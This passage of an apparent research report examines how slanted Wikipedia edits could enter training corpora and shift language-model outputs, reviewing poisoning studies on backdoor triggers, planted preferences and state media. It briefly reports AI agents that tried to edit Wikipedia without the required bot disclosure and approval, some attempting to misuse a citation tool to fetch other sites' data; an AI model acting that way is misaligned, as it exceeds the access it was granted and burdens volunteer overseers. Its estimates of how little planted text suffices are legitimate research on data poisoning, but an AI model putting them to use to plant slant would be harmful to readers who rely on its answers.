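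Miller and colleagues did not show that the Russian state was behind the blocked editors' edits to the article on the war. A member of the team told The Record that they "were never going to be able to do that". They also did not compare the blocked editors with editors in good standing. Links to state-affiliated outlets appeared in 3.2 percent of the blocked editors' edits to the article, but that rate might be normal, since editors can legitimately cite the Kremlin's website for what the Kremlin announced.

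The researchers searched for such links in everything the 86 editors had edited. The most affected pages included several on Crimea, but also pages on a Formula One season and the actress Fan Bingbing, so the links alone are a crude sign of manipulation. Although the study did not set out to find new offenders, it produced one unconfirmed lead, an unblocked, unregistered user whose edit was nearly identical to one by a known sockpuppet.

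In *Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues collected edits to Ukraine-related articles by 855 blocked editors and, for comparison, 1,133 unblocked ones. They used a language model to convert the text before and after each change into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then averaged these lists for each editor and grouped editors with similar averages into 176 clusters.

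The clusters mostly reflected the subjects people edited and did not separate blocked editors from the others. This is discouraging because the researchers had chosen the settings that best grouped editors blocked for the same reason.

The method did pick up some nearly identical edits. One cluster consisted of seven unregistered accounts in the same range of IP addresses. All seven had removed a link to the article on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, a passenger plane that Russian-controlled forces shot down over Ukraine in 2014. In a sample of their other edits, they also removed references to the incident from other articles. This is framing by omission, and the method found it because the accounts kept removing the same words. Wikipedia had already blocked all seven.

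Kurek, Budak and Gilbert (2024), in *Wikipedia in Wartime*, interviewed experienced editors who maintain the English articles on the Russia-Ukraine war. The editors had seen no conclusive evidence of a state-backed operation and no obvious signs of coordination, but they described experienced accounts that misapplied Wikipedia's policies to argue for a more favourable presentation of their side. According to a summary by the University of Michigan's School of Information, editors often took longer to find and remove biased or false material in peripheral articles. This lack of evidence is therefore more reassuring for the main article on the war than for the many smaller ones.

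### Learning only from people who were caught

The detectors for sockpuppets and paid editors have to learn from people whom Wikipedia has already caught. Let $x$ stand for an account's behaviour. Ideally, a detector would estimate the chance that someone who behaves like this is manipulating articles. But with labels from past cases, it estimates something else:

$$P(\text{caught} \mid x) = P(\text{manipulating} \mid x) \times P(\text{caught} \mid \text{manipulating}, x)$$

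A detector trained on the manipulators Wikipedia has caught can underrate those who are rarely caught. In a hypothetical example, half of aggressive editors and half of patient editors are manipulating articles, and Wikipedia catches 80 percent of the aggressive manipulators but only 1 percent of the patient ones. If only those who are caught are labeled as manipulators, a detector that learns perfectly from the labels will give aggressive editors a score of 40 percent and patient editors 0.5 percent, when the correct score for both is 50 percent.

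Testing the detector won't reveal the mistake if the test uses the same kind of labels. If Wikipedia has caught 100 manipulators and missed another 300, a detector that finds 90 of the 100 and none of the 300 will have a reported recall of 90 percent but a true recall of 22.5 percent. Some of the 300 may also be in the comparison group, labeled as honest editors.

Prieto Chavana and colleagues acknowledge that undetected manipulation may differ systematically from the known cases. Iannucci and colleagues found a hint of this on social media, where the methods that best separated known campaigns from ordinary accounts made no allowance for daily routines or viral posts. This suggests that the campaigns had not blended in with ordinary activity. The platforms may have caught the campaigns that were easiest to see.

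More thorough investigation would not necessarily produce better labels for contributors who follow the rules. A volunteer who uses one account, has no client and cites good sources may have done nothing that Wikipedia would block anyone for. To include such people in a training set, researchers would have to decide for themselves whose framing was unfair, and it is hard to agree on what a fair summary would be.

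### A slanted copy with its original

Researchers can do without labels when they have the same encyclopedia with and without the manipulation. In June 2023 a former director of Wikimedia Russia launched Ruwiki, a fork (a separately developed copy) of Russian Wikipedia. Its editors change articles to comply with Russian law. Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) compared the two sites in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*.

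The researchers checked 1,925,452 articles on a fork of Russian Wikipedia. If the latest version of an article on the fork also appeared in Russian Wikipedia's history, nobody on the fork had changed it. Otherwise, the researchers compared the fork's current text with the last version that the two sites shared.

Editors of the Russian Wikipedia fork changed only 33,664 articles, or 1.75 percent, and in almost half of those they changed only things like references, images or categories, not the text. But the changed articles accounted for 14.2 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views. The editors changed 77.5 percent of the articles connected with both Russia and Ukraine. Many of the changes were small, such as replacing "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic" or removing "invasion" and "war".

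Trokhymovych and colleagues used a language model to summarise the changes and help sort them by theme. About 44 percent of the changes concerned occupied territory, sanctions or the terminology of the war. After a round of corrections, the same model rated 92 percent of the changes as fitting their themes. The true figure may be lower because the model was evaluating sorting it had helped produce, but this doesn't affect the count of changed articles.

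The comparison works because everything after the last shared version is the work of the fork's editors. A live wiki has no such dividing line, so the differences between the 2022 and 2026 versions of the dam article will include corrections, news and other people's rewriting as well as any slanted additions. To separate the work of a hidden group from the rest, researchers would need to know who was in it. The 2022 version might already be slanted, since the group could have started earlier.

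Even in the Russian study, the method did not cover articles that the fork's editors had written from scratch, because there was no original to compare them with. For a live wiki, the nearest substitute is to compare language editions, as researchers did with the article on Jasenovac. But the editions have different authors and sources, so a difference between them is only a reason to look more closely.

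### Text and edits by AI

AI makes it easier to produce the kind of text that editors usually accept. Wiki Education, which runs Wikipedia editing programmes, used a detector called Pangram to check its participants' work for AI-written text. hapticpaper's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles created since 2022, or about 6 percent. The share among all new Wikipedia articles may differ. Wiki Education's original post, which has the same title, also reports 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, 314 of them for live articles.

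Invented citations were relatively rare in the flagged articles. A more serious problem was plausible text that cited a real source that didn't support it. An editor has to read the source to discover this, and Wiki Education's staff spent a lot of time doing so. Some articles were so hard to verify that the staff cut them to a few lines or recommended deleting them.

Wikipedia has had a guideline on AI-written text since March 2026, but editors can apply it only when they recognise that text as AI-written. WETBench, which can be used to test how well software recognises such text, contains 101,940 passages by people and machines in three languages and compares eight detectors. Even a good AI detector would be poor at detecting framing, because it would flag a chatbot's paragraph even if it was balanced and miss slanted text written by a person.

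AI agents can also edit pages themselves. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published an investigation into agents run by OpenAI. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation*, an article for The Record, that the agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without the disclosure and approval that the site requires of bots. The edits were never published. Some were "potentially malicious" attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites, which is unrelated to slanting an article.

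The Foundation began its own investigation only after reports that AI agents were trying to break into other websites. It found no evidence that the agents had used its sites to coordinate, but was concerned about how much effort it took to uncover what they had done. It also warned that agents might make misleading edits on a large scale, which volunteers would have to find and undo.

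## From the live page to the training corpus

A slanted sentence that lasts, and that nobody identifies as part of a campaign, still has to enter a corpus before a model can train on it. Suppose Ana's sentence about the dam, "The reservoir drowned ancient farming villages", has stood unchanged for two years. Software will copy the page, strip out the formatting, check the text for quality and look for duplicates. The developer will then decide how often to train on it, perhaps after another model has rewritten it. These steps can remove the sentence or increase the number of times it appears in training.

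Most of the evidence comes from open models, whose developers publish what they trained on. The companies behind the most popular chatbots reveal much less, and their practice may differ.

### Snapshots and crawls

A developer can take Wikipedia's text from a snapshot. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training data that includes the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks from March 2023. The developers used a program to remove the markup, then dropped pages of 25 words or fewer to get rid of templates and pages that the software had failed to read. None of these steps would remove or change Ana's sentence.

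The date of the snapshot matters more. The snapshot is from March 2023, more than two and a half years before Olmo 3 came out. Edits from a campaign or cleanup that started in April 2023 would not have reached the model through the snapshot.

Wikipedia text can also arrive through a web crawl. Common Crawl repeatedly copies a large part of the web, which may include Wikipedia's own pages and other sites' copies of them. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose training mix of about 450 billion tokens has no separate Wikipedia source, so any Wikipedia text in it would have to come from crawled pages. Crawls can be more recent than snapshots. The crawls used for Olmo 3 ran to the end of 2024, and when crawled documents were nearly identical, the developers kept the latest. Keeping the latest copy favours edits that are still on the page at the crawler's last visit.

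Short-lived edits can get into a snapshot too. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits to 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles could have entered a snapshot before anyone reverted them. That figure is a poor guide to the present risk, because it predates any effect of their warning to Wikipedia and because some developers have changed where they get the text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), a report on a model called Soofi S, lists FineWiki, a cleaned copy of Wikipedia made from a separate snapshot service, Wikimedia Enterprise. The figure also has little bearing on Ana's sentence, because text that stands for two years doesn't need to be timed to coincide with a snapshot.

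### What the filters remove

Crawled pages go through much harsher filtering than the Wikipedia snapshot. The Olmo 3 developers started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. They applied rules against spam, adult sites, heavy repetition, text in other languages and pages of unusual length, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Finally, they deleted repeats of passages of 500 bytes or more (around 80 words), keeping at least one occurrence of each, which removed another 14 percent of the text.

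None of these steps tests whether a page is fair. Most accept or reject whole documents, so they usually keep or remove a slanted sentence along with the rest of a well-written article. In an experiment consistent with this, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments on saved copies of web pages with comments containing planted content, and the pages passed the filters about as often as before.

Many developers also use a quality classifier, which scores each page by its resemblance to examples of good text. According to Graf and colleagues, these classifiers typically favor pages that resemble Wikipedia or have educational value. The Olmo 3 classifier was instead trained on chatbot conversations and a collection of simple explanations. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web corpus covering more than a thousand languages. Its developers set thresholds for several filters by measuring features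 of each language's Wikipedia, because a rule that suits one language can fail in another. German words, for example, are longer on average than English ones.

Through filters like these, Wikipedia also influences which other pages enter the training corpus. But the filters respond to style and form, so they would favour an encyclopedic page focused on the dam's benefits as readily as one focused on the loss of the villages.

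### Wikipedia's share

Wikipedia's share of training text has fallen steeply, mainly because developers have added far more text from other sources. According to Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia supplied over 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 1.5 percent of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3.

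These percentages measure different things. The figure for the Pile is a sampling weight, which is Wikipedia's share of the training text after the developers repeated some sources. They counted each Wikipedia article three times. The figure for Dolma 3 is Wikipedia's share of the documents available before the developers made their selection, or 6.67 million of 9.97 billion. Wikipedia's articles are shorter than the average document in that pool, so its share of the tokens is lower, at about 0.04 percent.

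Some developers repeat Wikipedia many times in their training data. The data for Soofi S's first training phase included English Wikipedia five times, and the data for the second phase, limited to what its developers considered high-quality text, included it twice. Given how much of each phase's data was used, the model trained on a typical English article about six times. Wikipedia made up 0.22 percent of the first phase and 0.32 percent of the second.

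The same report says Wikipedia's share rose from 0.6 percent to 1.3 percent in the final training phase of Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar shift towards sources such as Wikipedia in the last 20 percent of training. The developers of Soofi S argue that good text is most effective near the end, when each training step makes smaller changes to the model. If they are right, text from Wikipedia may influence the model more than its share suggests. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, gives a higher share for Wikipedia, 8.38 percent of one phase of 315 billion tokens.

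Olmo 3's developers, by contrast, used only 68 percent of the available tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks (2.51 billion of 3.69 billion), while repeating mathematical web pages more than four times and computer code about three times. They reasoned that a small source, even a valuable one, may have little effect in pretraining.

| Training text | What the figure counts | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|
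| BERT | Words | Over 75% |
| The Pile | Text after repetition | 1.5% |
| Dolma 3, before selection | Documents | 0.067% |
| Dolma 3, before selection | Tokens | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3 pretraining | Tokens after selection | 0.04% |
| Soofi S, first phase | Tokens after repetition | 0.22% |
| Soofi S, second phase | Tokens after repetition | 0.32% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, first phase | Tokens after repetition | 0.6% |
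| Nemotron 3 Nano, final phase | Tokens after repetition | 1.3% |
| Salamandra, one phase | Tokens after repetition | 8.38% |

The Dolma 3 and Olmo 3 rows include Wikibooks, and the Soofi S rows cover only the English edition.

For persistent framing, the on-topic share matters more than any of these. Suppose that $w$ tokens of Wikipedia text about the dam carry Ana's framing, that the model trains on them $k$ times, and that the training text contains $o$ other tokens about the dam, none of which share the framing. The on-topic share is then

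$$s = \frac{kw}{kw + o}$$

If Wikipedia has 2,000 slanted tokens about a minor dam and the rest of the web has 8,000, the share is 20 percent when the model sees everything once. If it sees the Wikipedia text six times, the share is 60 percent. A famous dam might have 20 million other tokens about it, and then even six repetitions give the slanted text only 0.06 percent. (These figures are invented.)

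The amount of other text can also shrink. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) studies state media, meaning news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. In English web crawls, the number of pages from editorially independent outlets, such as public broadcasters, fell several-fold from late 2024. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers blocking web crawlers. If the newspapers that reported on the dam also block crawlers, Wikipedia's share of the remaining text will grow even if nobody edits the article.

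### Copies, translations and rewritten articles

Wikipedia's licence lets other sites republish its text, so Ana's sentence may appear on pages she has never seen. Developers remove most such copies, but not all. The Olmo 3 developers divided the crawled documents into 32 groups and searched for near-copies within each group, so near-copies in different groups could both remain.

An article that a few other sites have republished might even get extra weight in a training corpus. The FineWeb2 developers keep one version of each duplicated document but record how many copies there were, and use that number to decide how often to repeat it, up to ten times. In French, documents with a moderate number of copies passed the quality filters more often than those with none or a great many, and the developers found a similar pattern in most other languages they checked.

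If a web page containing a slanted passage is translated for training, the passage can reach a model in a language whose Wikipedia never contained it. The developers of Nemotron 3 Nano translated web pages from nine languages, including Polish and Russian, into English and kept those that scored well for quality. For Soofi S, a German translation of an English web corpus supplied 571 billion of the 965 billion German tokens in the second phase.

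Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used a model to revise English Wikipedia articles for clarity and formatting, a process that removed the reference sections. Someone reading about the dam can see from the footnotes that the passage on the villages relies on a single newspaper. A model trained only on the revised article lacks that information, so it has less basis for treating the passage with caution.

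Another NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes turning Wikipedia into quiz questions. Software extracted informative factual statements from FineWiki articles, and a model wrote a question about each one. Adding the questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge from 40.24 to 50.16 percent. This is a large gain from a small source, though it concerns facts rather than framing. The method would remove some kinds of slant, such as slant created by the order of an article, but it would preserve omissions. If the article on Tarnbeck, the fictional kettle company, mentions the recall but not the free replacements, it can yield a question about the recall but none about the replacements.

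SYNTH, a dataset that the Soofi S developers also used, multiplies its source material the most. Its creators generated about 80 million samples, with over 41 billion words, from only 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, an average of about 1,360 samples and 700,000 words per article. In the first phase of Soofi S, the English part of SYNTH contributed 120 billion tokens, compared with 50 billion from English Wikipedia. A slant in one of the selected articles could spread very widely, but most of Wikipedia's millions of articles were not selected, and an article on a minor dam seems unlikely to have been.

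Rewriting could also remove a slant. Graf and colleagues tested this by having a model paraphrase poisoned web pages, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3 percent of 300 documents, as judged by another model. Cruder attacks survived far less often, with strings of random characters remaining in 1.2 percent of documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0 percent. In another test, harmful answers survived in 70 percent of documents, but the accompanying backdoor trigger survived in only 6.7 percent.

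Persistent framing uses the sort of fluent prose that did well in this test, but Graf and colleagues tested explicit claims, not emphasis or omission. A paraphrase might well change Ana's "drowned" to "submerged" and lose much of her tone. It is less likely to mention the electricity before the villages, and it can't restore a fact the article leaves out unless the model adds it from its own knowledge.

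### The chance of getting in

Graf and colleagues combine the steps before training into an inclusion probability:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

Here $P(\text{injectable})$ is the chance that an outsider can put text on a given page, $P(\text{captured})$ is the chance that the text is still there after a crawler copies the page and software extracts the words, and $P(\text{not filtered})$ is the chance that this text passes the filters. Each term assumes success at the steps before it.

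They estimated these terms for comments on web pages, using the filters from Dolma 3. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4 percent had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the comments that the researchers inserted into saved pages, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 percent. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's documents would be more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. Reaching that share would mean commenting on every page that allows comments, but someone who cares only about the dam needs far less text.

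The table applies Graf and colleagues' terms to Ana's sentence, using published figures for Olmo 3 where they exist. The researchers did not make this calculation for Wikipedia.

| Term | Web comment | Ana's surviving sentence |
|---|---|---|
| $P(\text{injectable})$ | 0.034 | 1, because it is already in the article |
| $P(\text{captured})$ | 0.719 | Unmeasured, but probably close to 1 if it was there on the snapshot date |
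| $P(\text{not filtered})$ | 0.055 | About 0.68, from the share of Wikipedia tokens used |
| Product | 0.0013 | At most about 0.68 |

The gap between the products is partly an artefact, because the Wikipedia column starts with a sentence that has already survived. A comment already on a page has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent, chance of reaching the training corpus, which is still far lower than the chance for Ana's sentence.

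The 0.68 is an average over Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and the figure for a particular article might be higher or lower. The chance of capture also depends on how long the developer trains. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes models that use the Dolma 3 training mix, and its figures imply that a run of 2 trillion tokens would include about 30 percent of the mix's Wikipedia text. Ana's sentence would then have about a 20 percent chance of capture (0.68 × 0.30). For Soofi S, which repeated all of FineWiki, the chance should be close to 100 percent if the sentence was in the copy that the developers used. The chance may be lower for a slant in a table, a caption or the box of key facts beside an article, since extraction programs can lose these.

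Repeating a sentence across articles makes it much harder to miss. If each of the five articles that mention Tarnbeck's recall has an independent 68 percent chance of inclusion, the chance that at least one gets in is

$$1 - (1 - 0.68)^5 \approx 0.997$$

The third premise requires some slanted text to enter the training corpus, which is the easier part to establish. It is much less certain that this text enters with enough weight, because that depends on the on-topic share.

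### Smaller languages

Languages with little text online are more exposed. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily fill a large part of the available text in such a language. The state media study shows how dependent some languages already are on a few publishers. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb, for pages from state outlets and found 118 million in 114 languages.

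| Language | State media's share of pages | Part of that share from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |

Government-controlled outlets therefore supplied about one in ten Uyghur pages. In English, state media of every kind made up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of each crawl. A high share doesn't imply propaganda, however. Norwegian Nynorsk also has a high share, but its state media pages come from an editorially independent broadcaster.

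A few volunteers can publish far less than a state broadcaster, but in the smallest languages they would not need to write much. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and only 474 of them have more than 1,000 documents. In 1,320 of the 1,868, over half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A few dozen encyclopedia articles could be a noticeable part of a model's training text in such a language. A group that controlled an entire Wikipedia edition, as the Croatian administrators did for years, could shape all of its articles.

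Scarcity also gives developers a reason to repeat text in training. Even for German, which is not a small language, the Soofi S developers planned to use one collection of high-quality web pages 8.4 times. Developers working with a smaller language may have to repeat their text even more.

This exposure has limits. A developer may leave a very small language out of the training corpus altogether. A multilingual model might also answer questions in such a language partly from what it learned in English, in which case a slant that dominates the text in that language could have less effect than its share suggests.

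### Assistants that read the live page

If an assistant searches the web, Ana's sentence could affect an answer within minutes of her saving it, provided the search tool fetches the current page rather than an older stored copy. The sentence doesn't have to stay on the page until a snapshot is taken or get through a corpus developer's filters.

The assistant also reads only a handful of documents, so if Wikipedia is one of three, it supplies roughly a third of the material, however many other pages about the dam exist. This makes famous subjects more exposed to a slanted article than they are in training, where the volume of other text dilutes it.

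Corrections take effect just as quickly. But brief vandalism matters more here than in training, because anyone who asks in the few minutes before a revert may receive the vandal's version. Persistent framing can affect both routes for as long as it stays on the page.

Researchers can also demonstrate the effect of a live page much more easily, without training a second model. They can ask a model the same question with and without the article, or with two versions of it, and compare the answers. If they know when an assistant fetched a page, they can usually find the exact revision in the page history.

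Li and colleagues ran a related experiment on 251 disputed territories. They gave four language models state media articles retrieved by a search, then asked which country each territory belonged to. The articles shifted the models' answers towards the publishing country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers.

In the same study, reading Wikipedia made the models agree more with the reference answers in 7 of 8 settings, while reading state media made them agree less in 8 of 16. Because the reference answers came from Wikipedia, this is weak evidence that Wikipedia makes models more accurate. It is better evidence that models tend to adopt the position of whatever they have just read, which is how a slanted article would influence them.

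The experiment used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, with stored articles rather than live pages. The models also had to choose between rival claimants, which is a much blunter measure than a change of emphasis. A current assistant that compares several sources might resist a slant better, or might repeat it because the article is well written and properly cited.

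## How much slanted text changes what a model says

Slanted text in a corpus matters only if it changes what the finished model tells people. This is the fourth premise, and it requires that the text change the pretrained model and that post-training leave at least some of the change in place. Researchers have tested both conditions by planting text in training data, but most of that text was much cruder than a sourced paragraph about a dam.

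### Why a backdoor needs so few documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 added documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and found that 100 were too few.

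Training data grew with model size, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. This backdoor's success depended on the number of documents rather than their percentage of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison.

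The likely reason is that gibberish follows the rare trigger every time it appears, whether the rest of the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion, so the model needs only enough examples to learn the pattern. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution in a larger corpus.

The number 250 does not apply to framing, because the corpus already contains other descriptions of most subjects. If 250 documents about a dam open with the flooded villages and 10,000 open with the electricity, the slanted documents are 2.4 percent of the total. Doubling the corpus would probably double the number of other documents about the dam, which would reduce the slanted share to 1.2 percent. It would not dilute a secret trigger in this way, because the added documents would not contain the trigger.

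The planted behaviour was also very simple. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor on pretrained models, before any post-training. A different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text.

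### Planted preferences

A planted preference resembles framing more than a backdoor does, because it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted preferences in models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted text included 50 comparisons that favoured one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson, and 50 false comparisons, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

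Zhang and colleagues then post-trained the models using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is better than the other. Afterwards, the researchers asked new questions about the same products and facts, and checked whether the models gave a higher probability to answers that favoured the planted choice. The poisoned models did so more often than unpoisoned models for both products and facts.

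This is good evidence that post-training does not always erase what a model learned in pretraining. But the amount of planted text was very large, at 100 million tokens (0.1 percent of 100 billion). Even if this was split equally among all 100 comparisons, each had about a million tokens, roughly as much text as a thousand average English Wikipedia articles. A group of volunteers could not write that much about the rivalry between two printer companies without somebody noticing.

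Zhang and colleagues tried much smaller amounts of planted text, but only with a backdoor that produced gibberish. The backdoor persisted through post-training when the planted text was just 0.001 percent of the total. For the reasons above, instilling a preference might take far more planted text.

Another of their backdoors, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. Post-training worked directly against this backdoor because it included many examples of how to respond to such requests, but it presumably included few examples about printers. If that explains the difference, whether the effects of poisoning survive depends partly on which subjects the post-training data cover.

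Graf and colleagues tested whether smaller amounts of slanted text could change a model's preferences between three pairs of rivals: Boeing and Airbus, Citroën and Renault, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 as planted text and kept 20 for testing. The planted text made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety examples, which contained no planted text.

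Their score is the percentage of test questions on which the model preferred the planted choice to its rival. Unpoisoned models scored between 51 and 57 percent. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% planted | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Post-trained, 0.001% planted | Post-trained, 0.01% | Post-trained, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
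| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The pretrained models were easy to influence. In the largest model, the score shifted by 11.2 points when planted text made up one token in 100,000. Using 100 times as much planted text raised the shift only to 19.0 points.

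That amount was a small share of the corpus but still a lot of text. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose was around 520,000 tokens. There were only 40 short examples, so the model must have seen each one roughly 200 times. Persistent framing would normally give a model fewer and more varied examples.

The table also suggests that the absolute amount of planted text matters for preferences, as it does for backdoors. All the models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant more planted text for a larger model. The 65-million-parameter model at the middle dose and the 709-million-parameter model at the lowest dose both trained on between 250,000 and 300,000 planted tokens. Their scores shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though the larger model trained on about eleven times as much other text.

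One possible explanation is that the larger model learned more from each example. Another is that the planted text had little direct competition. The web contains a lot about Boeing and Airbus, but probably few short passages saying that one is better than the other for pilots or cargo airlines. If so, a slanted sentence competes mainly with text that answers the same question, which may be much rarer than text on the same subject.

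Post-training removed most of the effect. At the lowest dose, the shift in the largest model fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. Some of the remaining shift in the two largest models may be noise, because it does not rise steadily with the dose and each pair of companies had only 20 test questions.

These figures come from planted text that Graf and colleagues formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. They also tested the same kind of content as plain prose, which is closer to what an encyclopedia contains. At the highest dose, plain prose shifted the largest pretrained model by 18.2 points, but the effect was gone after post-training, when the model scored 0.3 points lower than an unpoisoned one. In the smallest model, about half of the shift remained after post-training (9.0 of 17.7 points).

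Part of the decline may come from how the researchers tested the models. They tested each pretrained model in the same format as its planted text but tested every post-trained model in a chat format. A model that learned a preference from prose may express it less strongly in chat, even if post-training has not weakened it.

### From small models to large ones

The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters in the backdoor experiments, 7 billion in the experiments on preferences after a single large dose, and 1.3 billion in the experiments on preferences at several doses. The most capable commercial models are probably much larger, and their developers train them on far more text.

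Graf and colleagues found that less of the effect of slanted text survived post-training in larger models. At the highest dose, the share that survived fell from about 40 percent in the smallest model to 14 percent in the largest. Larger models may simply learn more from the same post-training examples. If the trend continues, large assistants should be hard to influence with slanted text. Developers of commercial models also do much more post-training than Graf and colleagues did, usually including reinforcement learning.

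But Zhang and colleagues still found planted preferences after post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and they saw no clear relationship between model size and how well the preferences survived. Their training differed from that of Graf and colleagues in several ways, including the post-training data and the use of planted text that imitated the chat formats of five well-known assistants. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so it is too early to conclude that an effect must vanish in a large model.

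Contributors may also slant text about subjects that post-training barely covers. If post-training mainly corrects answers that resemble its examples, a slant about a minor dam could survive it better than a preference for Boeing. None of these experiments tested an obscure subject.

Both studies of preferences also measured which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability. A real assistant writes its own answer, so this score could detect a slant that no user would see, or miss one that users would. Asked whether Boeing is better than Airbus, an assistant might describe the strengths of both and recommend neither, even if its probabilities lean slightly towards one. It might also decline to pick a winner but describe one company's accidents in more detail.

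All the planted text in these experiments made explicit claims. Nobody planted true, sourced passages that were slanted only by the order of their facts or by what they left out. An omission is harder for a model to pick up than a claim such as "Boeing is the better manufacturer", because the model has to learn that something usually does not appear.

### Six studies of state media

Governments have already put large amounts of slanted text online, so researchers can look for its effects in commercial models without planting any themselves. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six studies to argue that state media have influenced widely used chatbots. Most of the studies concern state-coordinated media in China, the researchers' term for newspaper articles based on government scripts and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes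 officially approved content.

The first study found that about 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web pages, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. These were 1.64 percent of the corpus's Chinese-language documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the proportion was about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other pages before it reached the corpus.

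The companies behind commercial models do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether the models had memorised state-coordinated media. The researchers collected 20-word phrases typical of that media and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests that the companies had trained on state-coordinated text.

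The third study is the most relevant to persistent framing because the researchers controlled what the model read. They took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections:

- news articles scripted by the government;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
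- ordinary Chinese web pages, matched by length, from which the researchers had removed anything resembling state-coordinated media.

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave each copy the same post-training in English. Then they asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a Llama 2 model given only the post-training. If training on the documents had made no difference, the new answers would have been more favourable about half the time.

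After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers than before almost 80 percent of the time. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

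The comparison between scripted and unscripted articles is the closest this literature comes to testing framing. Both collections came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar topics, so the difference between their effects must come largely from how the articles presented those topics. The articles were matched only approximately, using categories as broad as business or local politics, so two matched articles could be about different events.

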